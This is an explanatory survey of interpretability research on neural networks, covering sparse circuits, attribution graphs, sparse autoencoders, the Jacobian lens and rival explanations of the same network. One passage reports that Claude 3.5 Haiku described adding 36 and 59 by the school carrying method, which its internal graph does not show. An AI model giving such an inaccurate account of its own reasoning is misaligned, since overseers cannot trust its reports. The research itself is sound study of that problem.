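The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections between them. The nodes are neurons, attention channels and places where a layer reads or writes information. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might be able to trace what they do even without knowing the task.

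Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. When they tested the full model on long nested lists, it did wrongly write a single bracket. They could also make it wrongly write two by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list.

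The researchers used the circuit to predict a failure before they had seen it, which is what a good design explanation should make possible. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists. This suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way, although different methods can share a weakness.

The team examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even among these, the bracket circuit was much more entangled than the one for quotation marks. It had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the model, counting some smaller parts that the researchers left out of their explanation. For more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread across nodes that also had other functions.

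*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights can be explained without first choosing a task. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained this way, far more than in ordinary models. If this continues to hold, researchers could read such a model one connection at a time, much as Olah hoped when he called the weights the code.

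Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to use. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

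They have therefore begun to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of an opening quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but this approach could give researchers readable accounts of ordinary models.

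### What changes with size

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the one ARC failed to explain. Researchers understand it better partly because a few frequencies capture the neat mathematical structure of its task. They also hold their explanation to a lower standard, since nobody has had to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights. A small network may be harder to read than a larger one if it has to use a few neurons for many jobs, which would agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that sparse models are more readable when they are larger.

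Depth is a more serious problem. ARC could explain its smallest network by checking every combination of active and inactive neurons, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Errors in approximate descriptions also pass from one layer to the next, as Gross and colleagues found even in a model with a single layer. A large language model has dozens of layers, so researchers would need to know which errors cancel.

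ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a large language model fully must first be able to understand small networks like ARC's, because large models can easily do the same tasks. This argument is convincing for an explanation that has to account for every error. It is less convincing for an explanation meant to guide repairs, since a mechanic can know what each part of an engine does without being able to calculate how often the engine will stall.

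These successes also don't answer Lillicrap and Kording's argument that much of what a network learns can't be compressed. Adding, finding the largest number and matching quotation marks all follow short rules that people knew before they trained the networks. None of these tasks requires a store of unrelated facts, such as facts about balloons. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

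Whether lessons from small networks apply to large ones depends on whether the same circuits recur in both, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe as an unproven hypothesis. Gao and colleagues suggest testing it by building a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for their common patterns in the most advanced systems. They also suggest training a sparse model to match an advanced one only on a narrow range of important behavior, such as deception. This would take far fewer resources, but the explanation would cover only the situations the researchers had thought to include.

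## How much of a large language model has been explained

Gao and colleagues made their models readable by restricting the weights, but the language models most people use have no such restriction. Since 2022, researchers have explained parts of several ordinary models. They have measured their progress in very different units, including attention heads, features, prompts and lost computing power.

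### One kind of sentence in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary. The model has 144 attention heads, and they assigned roles to 26 of them. For a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", nine heads help detect that the name has appeared before. Some attend directly to the first "John". Others divide the job: one head marks the word after the first "John" as following that name, and another finds the mark when the name comes up again.
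2. At the end of the text, four heads pick up this signal and steer the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Of the other ten heads, eight copy names mainly when researchers disable the name movers, and two make "Mary" less likely. An engineer probably wouldn't have planned heads that work against the right answer. The team guessed that these two keep the model from being too confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

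To test the circuit, the team replaced the activations of every head outside it with averages and compared the output scores of the two names. On average, the full model scored "Mary" 3.56 higher than "John", and the circuit alone scored it 3.10 higher, or 87% as much. The scores are logarithmic, so "Mary" was about 35 times as likely as "John" in the full model and about 22 times as likely in the circuit.

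The averages came from sentences of the same form with other names. They preserved what all such sentences have in common, including that a name should come next, so the circuit only had to choose the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied choices like this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that the scores of this and other published circuits depended heavily on them. The scores also depended on whether they removed whole heads or only the connections between heads. The 87% therefore applies only to one sentence pattern and one ablation method, and the same 26 heads can score very differently under another method.

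### Millions of features at one layer

Working out a large model's circuits one at a time would take far too long, so in 2024 researchers tried to catalog features instead. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the activations of a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature activated on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. When the team fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge.

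But the catalog had large gaps. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a test on 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. The model could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. To test how much it captured, they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

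The same autoencoder can look much worse when its error is measured as an equivalent reduction in training compute than as the percentage of loss recovered, which researchers usually report. Suppose that training with ten times the computing power lowers a model's loss by 11%, from 2.24 to 2.00. If an autoencoder raises the loss back to 2.24, the model does only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. If removing the layer would raise the loss to 10, the same autoencoder recovers 7.76 ÷ 8.00 of the loss, or 97%.

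Bushnaq notes that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. These increases also come from replacing activations at a single layer. Following a computation from input to output requires replacing activations at many layers at once, and the errors may add up.

### How to make an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to follow such computations in two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer test model. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features contributed to one token of a model's output and how strongly those features affected each other.

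They begin by building a replacement model, in which features take the place of all the original model's neurons. A sparse autoencoder only describes activations, so they use a transcoder, which predicts a neuron layer's output from its input, using a few active features. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest set for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.

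For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The team left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so this was a fairly hard test. The transcoder's errors were about twice as large for Haiku (21.7%) as for the 18-layer model (11.5%).

A replacement that is so often wrong can't explain a particular answer on its own. For each prompt, the researchers add the difference between what each layer of neurons produced and what the transcoder predicted. These corrections, called error nodes, make the replacement's output match the original model's exactly. But they have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can tell what they represent or where they came from.

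The team also copies the attention shares from the original model's run on the prompt and holds them fixed, along with the scaling factors that keep activations in a standard range. The total input to each feature is then a simple sum, in which each earlier feature contributes

contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

If feature A has an activation of 4 and the weight from A to B is 0.5, A contributes 2 to B's input. If another feature contributes 3 and an error node contributes 1, B's total input is 6, and the features in the graph account for five sixths of it.

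Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The last step is to calculate how much each node influences the answer along all possible paths, and to remove the least influential. Ameisen and colleagues show how this affects one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from parts still in the graph, excluding error nodes. The table shows that two of the tests for a design explanation conflict, because a graph short enough to take in at a glance fails to account for over 40% of that input.

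Completeness is also a lenient measure because it counts each step separately. If a chain has three steps and 80% of the input at each step comes from known features, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the influence passes through known features all the way. The researchers also report this stricter figure. One of their example graphs was 80% complete, but only 61% of its influence avoided error nodes from start to finish.

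### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of the method because researchers can check a feature on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. For "36+59=", the graph contains two main routes, which run at the same time:

- Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92.
- Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

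The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and the architecture makes some step of this kind necessary. A feature's input is the sum of what it gets from each number, say *f* from the first and *g* from the second. To respond to every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, a single feature would need

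f(1) + g(4) > 0 and f(2) + g(3) > 0

Adding these together and regrouping gives

[f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model has to detect particular pairs before it can represent their sum.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activations of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" left the rough-size route mostly intact, and the model's answer was 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have produced a number ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The experiments confirmed that there are two routes, but also showed that the team could not yet predict what disrupting a route would produce.

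The model also uses the same parts in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998. Reusing a part in this way helps keep an explanation short, because one description covers all its uses.

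When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in schools. Nothing like this method appeared in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to describe addition by separate processes. Its training text contains many explanations of the school method, which it can imitate, while gradient descent produced a different method for getting the right numbers. A person who asks a model how it works may therefore get a good design explanation of a method the model did not use.

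### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples came from this quarter, and they stress that even these show only a small fraction of what the model did. A trained researcher could usually get the overall picture from a successful graph in one to two hours, not counting any experiments to check it.

Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to it. This gap is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows the model copying the letter B from beside 1945, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

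Error nodes can also hide the whole computation. In one test, a user asked for malware in garbled spelling and the model refused. Almost every node at the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. Transcoders do worst on unusual text like this, which is often where safety researchers most need an explanation.

A graph also contains only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, features for being unable to answer are active, and the model declines. The name Michael Jordan suppresses those features. To explain why the model answers the question about Jordan, researchers have to add these inactive features, which the graph omits by default, and they found the right ones only by comparing the two prompts.

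The features that do appear may still misrepresent the model's steps. A cross-layer transcoder feature in an early layer can write directly to much later ones, so it can skip stages the original model goes through. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a report on a week-long project, tested this on a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step effects that gave the same outputs, and the sparsity penalty encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case in a real model. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the standard cross-layer graph did not.

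They also made the same change to a feature in the replacement and in the original, and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighboring steps than about a whole chain from input to output.

### Labels that look alike

Attribution graphs also depend on people labeling the features correctly. Even with addition, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they judged features only by the texts that activated them. For example, they thought the feature for the pair 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. They could correct this mistake because they had the full table of sums, but no such table exists for features about refusal or deception.

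*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example from the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features were active on the word "green", and both would have been labeled "green" from the usual evidence. Reversing one changed the model's answer to "Red", while reversing the other had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features for the color codes that web designers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, reversing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

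They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one in each group that could change the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. They scored the ranking as

(rank of the correct feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

so a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. With information about the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, it scored 0.355. Ten groups make a small test, and the features were chosen to be confusing. Even so, a catalog of millions of labeled features may explain much less than its size suggests if the labels don't show which features matter.

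### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons add, needs no dictionary of features. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which one list of numbers changes with another. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream would change the model's final activations, at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

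J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

scores = U × normalize(J × h)

Here *h* is the list of activations to be read, and *U* is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that *h* would, on average, make the model more likely to write.

Suppose *h* is (2, 1), and the model's final layer reads the first number as "nine" and the second as "red". Reading *h* directly would rank "nine" first. But if the later layers usually swap the two numbers, *J* × *h* is (1, 2), and the lens ranks "red" first. Models can represent the same thing differently in different layers, and the lens corrects for this. *J* is averaged over prompts because a calculation for one prompt would mostly show how the model was using the activations in that prompt.

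In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the rest of the word in the last layers. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model answered that it had thought of rugby.

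The lens covers only a small part of what a model computes. Combinations of at most about 25 lens directions, roughly the number in meaningful use at any time, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. For the representation of a particular concept, they typically accounted for 6% to 7%.

That small share strongly affects what the model can report. When the researchers asked the model to think of something and then swapped only this part of the concept's representation for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining 93%, adjusted to the same overall strength, succeeded in 5%. When the researchers suppressed the part that the lens reads, the model struggled with complex reasoning but could still write fluently and understand its input, so most routine language processing must happen elsewhere.

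The lens's readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that fit into a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, distinguishes the space in which the model reasons from the part of the activations that the lens picks out, which is meant to approximate that space. A word in the lens shows what a model is representing but not how it got there, so researchers still need circuits to explain the steps from "nine" to "seven".

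Three months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described the improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate table of rates for each cluster, and combines the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. They published the code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model.

Work on open models matters because outsiders can't inspect the weights of Claude or GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, published replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for several models, so people can use the method without calculating the averages themselves. These projects make it easier to check which results hold beyond one company's models,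 although a method that works on many models can miss the same things in all of them.

### Many mechanisms at once

Lindsey and colleagues saw several mechanisms working in parallel, like the two routes for adding 36 and 59, in almost every prompt they studied. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one route goes from Dallas to Texas and then, with the word "capital", to Austin, while another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento", so the two-step route affects the answer.

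In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz describe this parallel use of different mechanisms as one way language models differ from human thinking. They arrange the mechanisms in a hierarchy. The lowest level consists of memorized passages, statistics about short runs of words, and rough rules of thumb. The next consists of features that connect many descriptions of the same thing, followed by facts represented as links between features, and finally compact circuits that capture a general principle. The higher mechanisms don't replace the lower ones. On this view, a model may use both memorized sums and an understanding of addition on the same sum, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two it has.

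Training removed the memorized answers from the network that adds modulo 113 once the circle method was in place, but a large language model seems to keep any method that helps. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article on the workspace results, describes an experiment in which the model had at least two ways of using the fact that a text was in Spanish. One supported ordinary processing of the text, and the other let the model name the language and reason about it. The researchers' intervention disrupted only the second.

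Parallel mechanisms make a design explanation longer and a partial explanation less reliable. Suppose the two-step route raises the score of "Austin" by 3, the shortcut raises it by 2, and the best wrong answer has a score of 4. The model is right only because both routes contribute, so someone who had found just one would expect it to fail. A small town that is rarely mentioned with its state capital may have no shortcut, and the model could fail even though the two-step route works as before. To predict whether the model will answer correctly, researchers need to know every important route and how much each one contributes for a given input.

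Each route in these examples is simple enough to describe in a sentence, so the mechanisms may still be understandable. But an explanation made up of a great many such routes would be more like a handbook than a formula. Lindsey and colleagues report that the most consistent finding of their work was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts.

### What a percentage counts

Jacob Hilton gave the lowest estimate in October 2026, when he criticized Cammarata's essay and said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a news summary based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the figure without a method for calculating it. The figure is best read as an informed judgment, since there is no agreed unit for measuring a model's workings.

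The share of GPT-2 Small that the circuit explains depends on what is counted. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's attention heads. Each head has about 197,000 weights, so the circuit contains about 5 million of the model's 124 million parameters, or 4%. The circuit reproduces 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but only in one kind of sentence, which is a negligible share of what the model can write. If a weight counts as explained only when we know what it does, the share is close to zero, because the team described what each head does but not how its individual weights do it.

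Some units also lack a known total. Researchers can count the features they have found, but they don't know how many a model has, and a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku write the word "during" by testing twelve prompts that the model completed with that word. They found many features that promoted the word, but none that was active in all twelve prompts. Counting each of these features separately would raise the number found without adding much understanding.

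Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. That is 9,000 times Hilton's figure of 0.01%, but both could be right, because a neuron can have a clear label while its effects on thousands of other neurons remain unexplained. Hilton's upper limit would be 100 million parameters in a model with a trillion. ARC, where Hilton works, has not yet explained its 432-parameter network to its own standard, so the limit is high by that standard.

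For safety, the most important quantity is the share of dangerous behavior that researchers would detect, and none of these figures measures it. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that if they searched a model with attribution graphs and found nothing wrong, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

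## Whether there is one correct explanation to find

When researchers estimate how much of a model they have explained, they assume that it has one full explanation. This assumption is safe for a clock, because the clockmaker's drawings specify what each gear is for, but a trained network has no such drawings. If two explanations assign different functions to the network's parts and both pass every test, either the tests are too weak or the network has no single design.

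A milder worry is that different networks may do the same task in different ways, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that many datasets allow many equally good models, and that a variable important in one may be unimportant in another. Each network can still have a definite design, just as a spring clock and a battery clock each have one, although a repairer who knows only one of the clocks will struggle with the other.

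### Six neurons and 45,000 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. An explanation had to identify the simpler logical steps that the network takes and the neurons that carry them out. Several sets of steps can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

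The team tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with all the other parts removed. They then listed the logical steps that each neuron in a circuit could stand for. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It detects that at least one input is 1 if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", or that both are 1 if we count only activations above 1.5. The team kept the interpretations that were consistent across a whole circuit, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

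They also worked in the other direction, starting from a program and using swaps of activations to look for it in the network. They tried only two programs, and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed every swap, including at least one for each program.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the team increased each of the two layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with programs. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

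Some of these rival explanations are less serious than others. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be the one the full network relies on, and XOR has only four input combinations, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also count the same program in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network that computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next has that value in both places. The two different programs that passed every activation-swapping test are harder to dismiss, because this kind of test is one of the strictest researchers have.

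### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found rival circuits in GPT-2 for completing the sentence about John and Mary. They searched for a circuit that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the model's total, and shared only 96. Both scored the right name above the wrong one every time. The team also found a circuit with three connections, and could find other good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

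One check suggests that GPT-2 does not simply contain two independent mechanisms. With the first circuit removed and everything else kept, the model chose the right name 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are vital, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. A search for pieces that work in isolation can also put together a method that the full model never uses.

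Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C", using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of token also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The same tests detected the difference in small networks that did use two different rules. So the circuits from each model were probably different samples of one mechanism.

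*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its rival circuits were not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one version of a task can work badly on another version, and suggests that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. In that case, two circuits can both be right, each for different examples.

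### What a better test can rule out

Cammarata's essay on readable neurons includes a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B correctly answers with "Scar". The answer depends on first identifying Simba. After researchers removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how many neurons in such a group are necessary. For groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group by replacing their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step.

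The full group changed the model's preferred answer for 28 of 32 riddles. For 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so the two subsets are better described as parts of one explanation than as two rival explanations. For example, if the right answer leads by 3.5 points and each of the 12 neurons can take away 1 point, any four neurons will change the answer. There are 495 ways to choose four, and a single explanation, that each neuron takes away 1 point, covers them all. With a lead of 6.5 points, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and 12 neurons can't be split into two groups of seven. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate groups less often when the model was more confident, although he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

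Another of his experiments shows how a stricter test can rule out a false explanation. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When he instead replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, the lead barely changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, rather than information about a particular capital such as Paris. From the first test alone, most researchers would have concluded that these neurons help the model recall the capital.

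### Features that depend on the random start

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders face a similar problem, because the features they find depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it closely matched one feature in the other autoencoder in both its encoder and decoder directions. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

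Even among nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so any one autoencoder misses meaningful features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

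The features that vary may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Features that almost never reappeared responded mainly to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words, and removing them did much less harm than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The rarely reappearing features also lay in much the same region of activation space each time, but each autoencoder divided that region differently.

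Readable features may show nothing about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with random parameters. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the team measured how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. The scores were often close to those for trained models, particularly in the larger models. But features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

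In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The team also created artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so the correct dictionary was known. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Autoencoders can therefore miss a correct dictionary that exists, so their disagreement about a real model doesn't show that the model lacks one.

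### The clock and the pizza

Addition on a circle is the best-known case of one task with several solutions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. Both kinds placed the numbers around a circle. The networks that learned their attention shares seemed to add the two angles, the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong's team called the Clock. The networks with fixed, equal attention used the point halfway between the two numbers, like the network that Yip and colleagues later explained. Zhong's team called this method the Pizza because the possible answers divide the inside of the circle into slices.

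On a 12-hour dial, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives the right answer, 6. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the center of the dial, which has no direction. The difference shows in the score that each method gives to a possible answer *c*:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

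The extra factor is 0.5 for 1 and 5, and zero for 1 and 7. A Pizza network compensates for this by using several circles with different step sizes, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. One such network got 32.8% of the sums right when left with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

The two methods predict different mistakes, so researchers can tell which one a network uses. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for only 75%. This suggests that there was a fact about how that network worked. Other networks seemed to combine the two methods. The numbers formed clean circles in only about a third of the successful one-layer networks, and the team left the rest largely unexplained.

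In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the two methods are different. They examined two of the original networks, one of each kind, and looked at all the neurons for one circle together. A true Clock would put the sums on the rim of a circle, but in both networks the sums filled the inside, as halfway points do. The researchers concluded that the Clock does not occur in practice. If they are right, networks with learned attention do use circles, but Nanda and colleagues' account of how attention multiplies the coordinates is wrong for these networks, even though their overall explanation passed many tests.

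McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all these networks use the same method when it is described more abstractly. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of similar candidates, and the groups overlap at the right one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks would then differ in the way that programs do when they implement one algorithm differently. The abstract description fits more networks, but it doesn't predict which pairs of numbers will be difficult for a particular network.

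### Why finding a circuit is hard

Even if a network has one best circuit, researchers may be unable to find it. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the problem of finding circuits are intractable for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, any method that solves every case of these problems needs time that grows explosively as networks get larger. Many of the problems stay hard even if researchers accept an approximate answer, though some more modest searches are tractable.

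These results are about the worst case. To prove that a problem is hard, mathematicians usually construct special cases that encode a difficult puzzle, and training may never produce a network like that. Planning the shortest delivery route is also hard in the worst case, yet companies plan good routes every day. Researchers may still find the circuits in GPT-2, but the proofs do rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network. Researchers who use a shortcut therefore can't assume that they have found the smallest circuit, unless they show that trained networks have some property that makes the search easier.

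Méloux and colleagues suggest that this hardness may leave the choice between explanations permanently open. One explanation could still be correct, because a question can have an answer that nobody can calculate. For example, every chess position is either a win for one side or a draw under perfect play, even if nobody can work out which.

### When rival descriptions can both be right

Better tests are the right response to circuits that work only in isolation, neurons that matter for every question, and readable features in random networks. They might also rule out some of the explanations for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues recommend a fuller version of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of a network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out, but nobody has shown that this would leave only one explanation.

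Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help in choosing between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who favor simpler explanations, note that two teams have published incompatible accounts of what appeared to be the same network. But simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and it would be strange to reject a completely different account because it used one more neuron.

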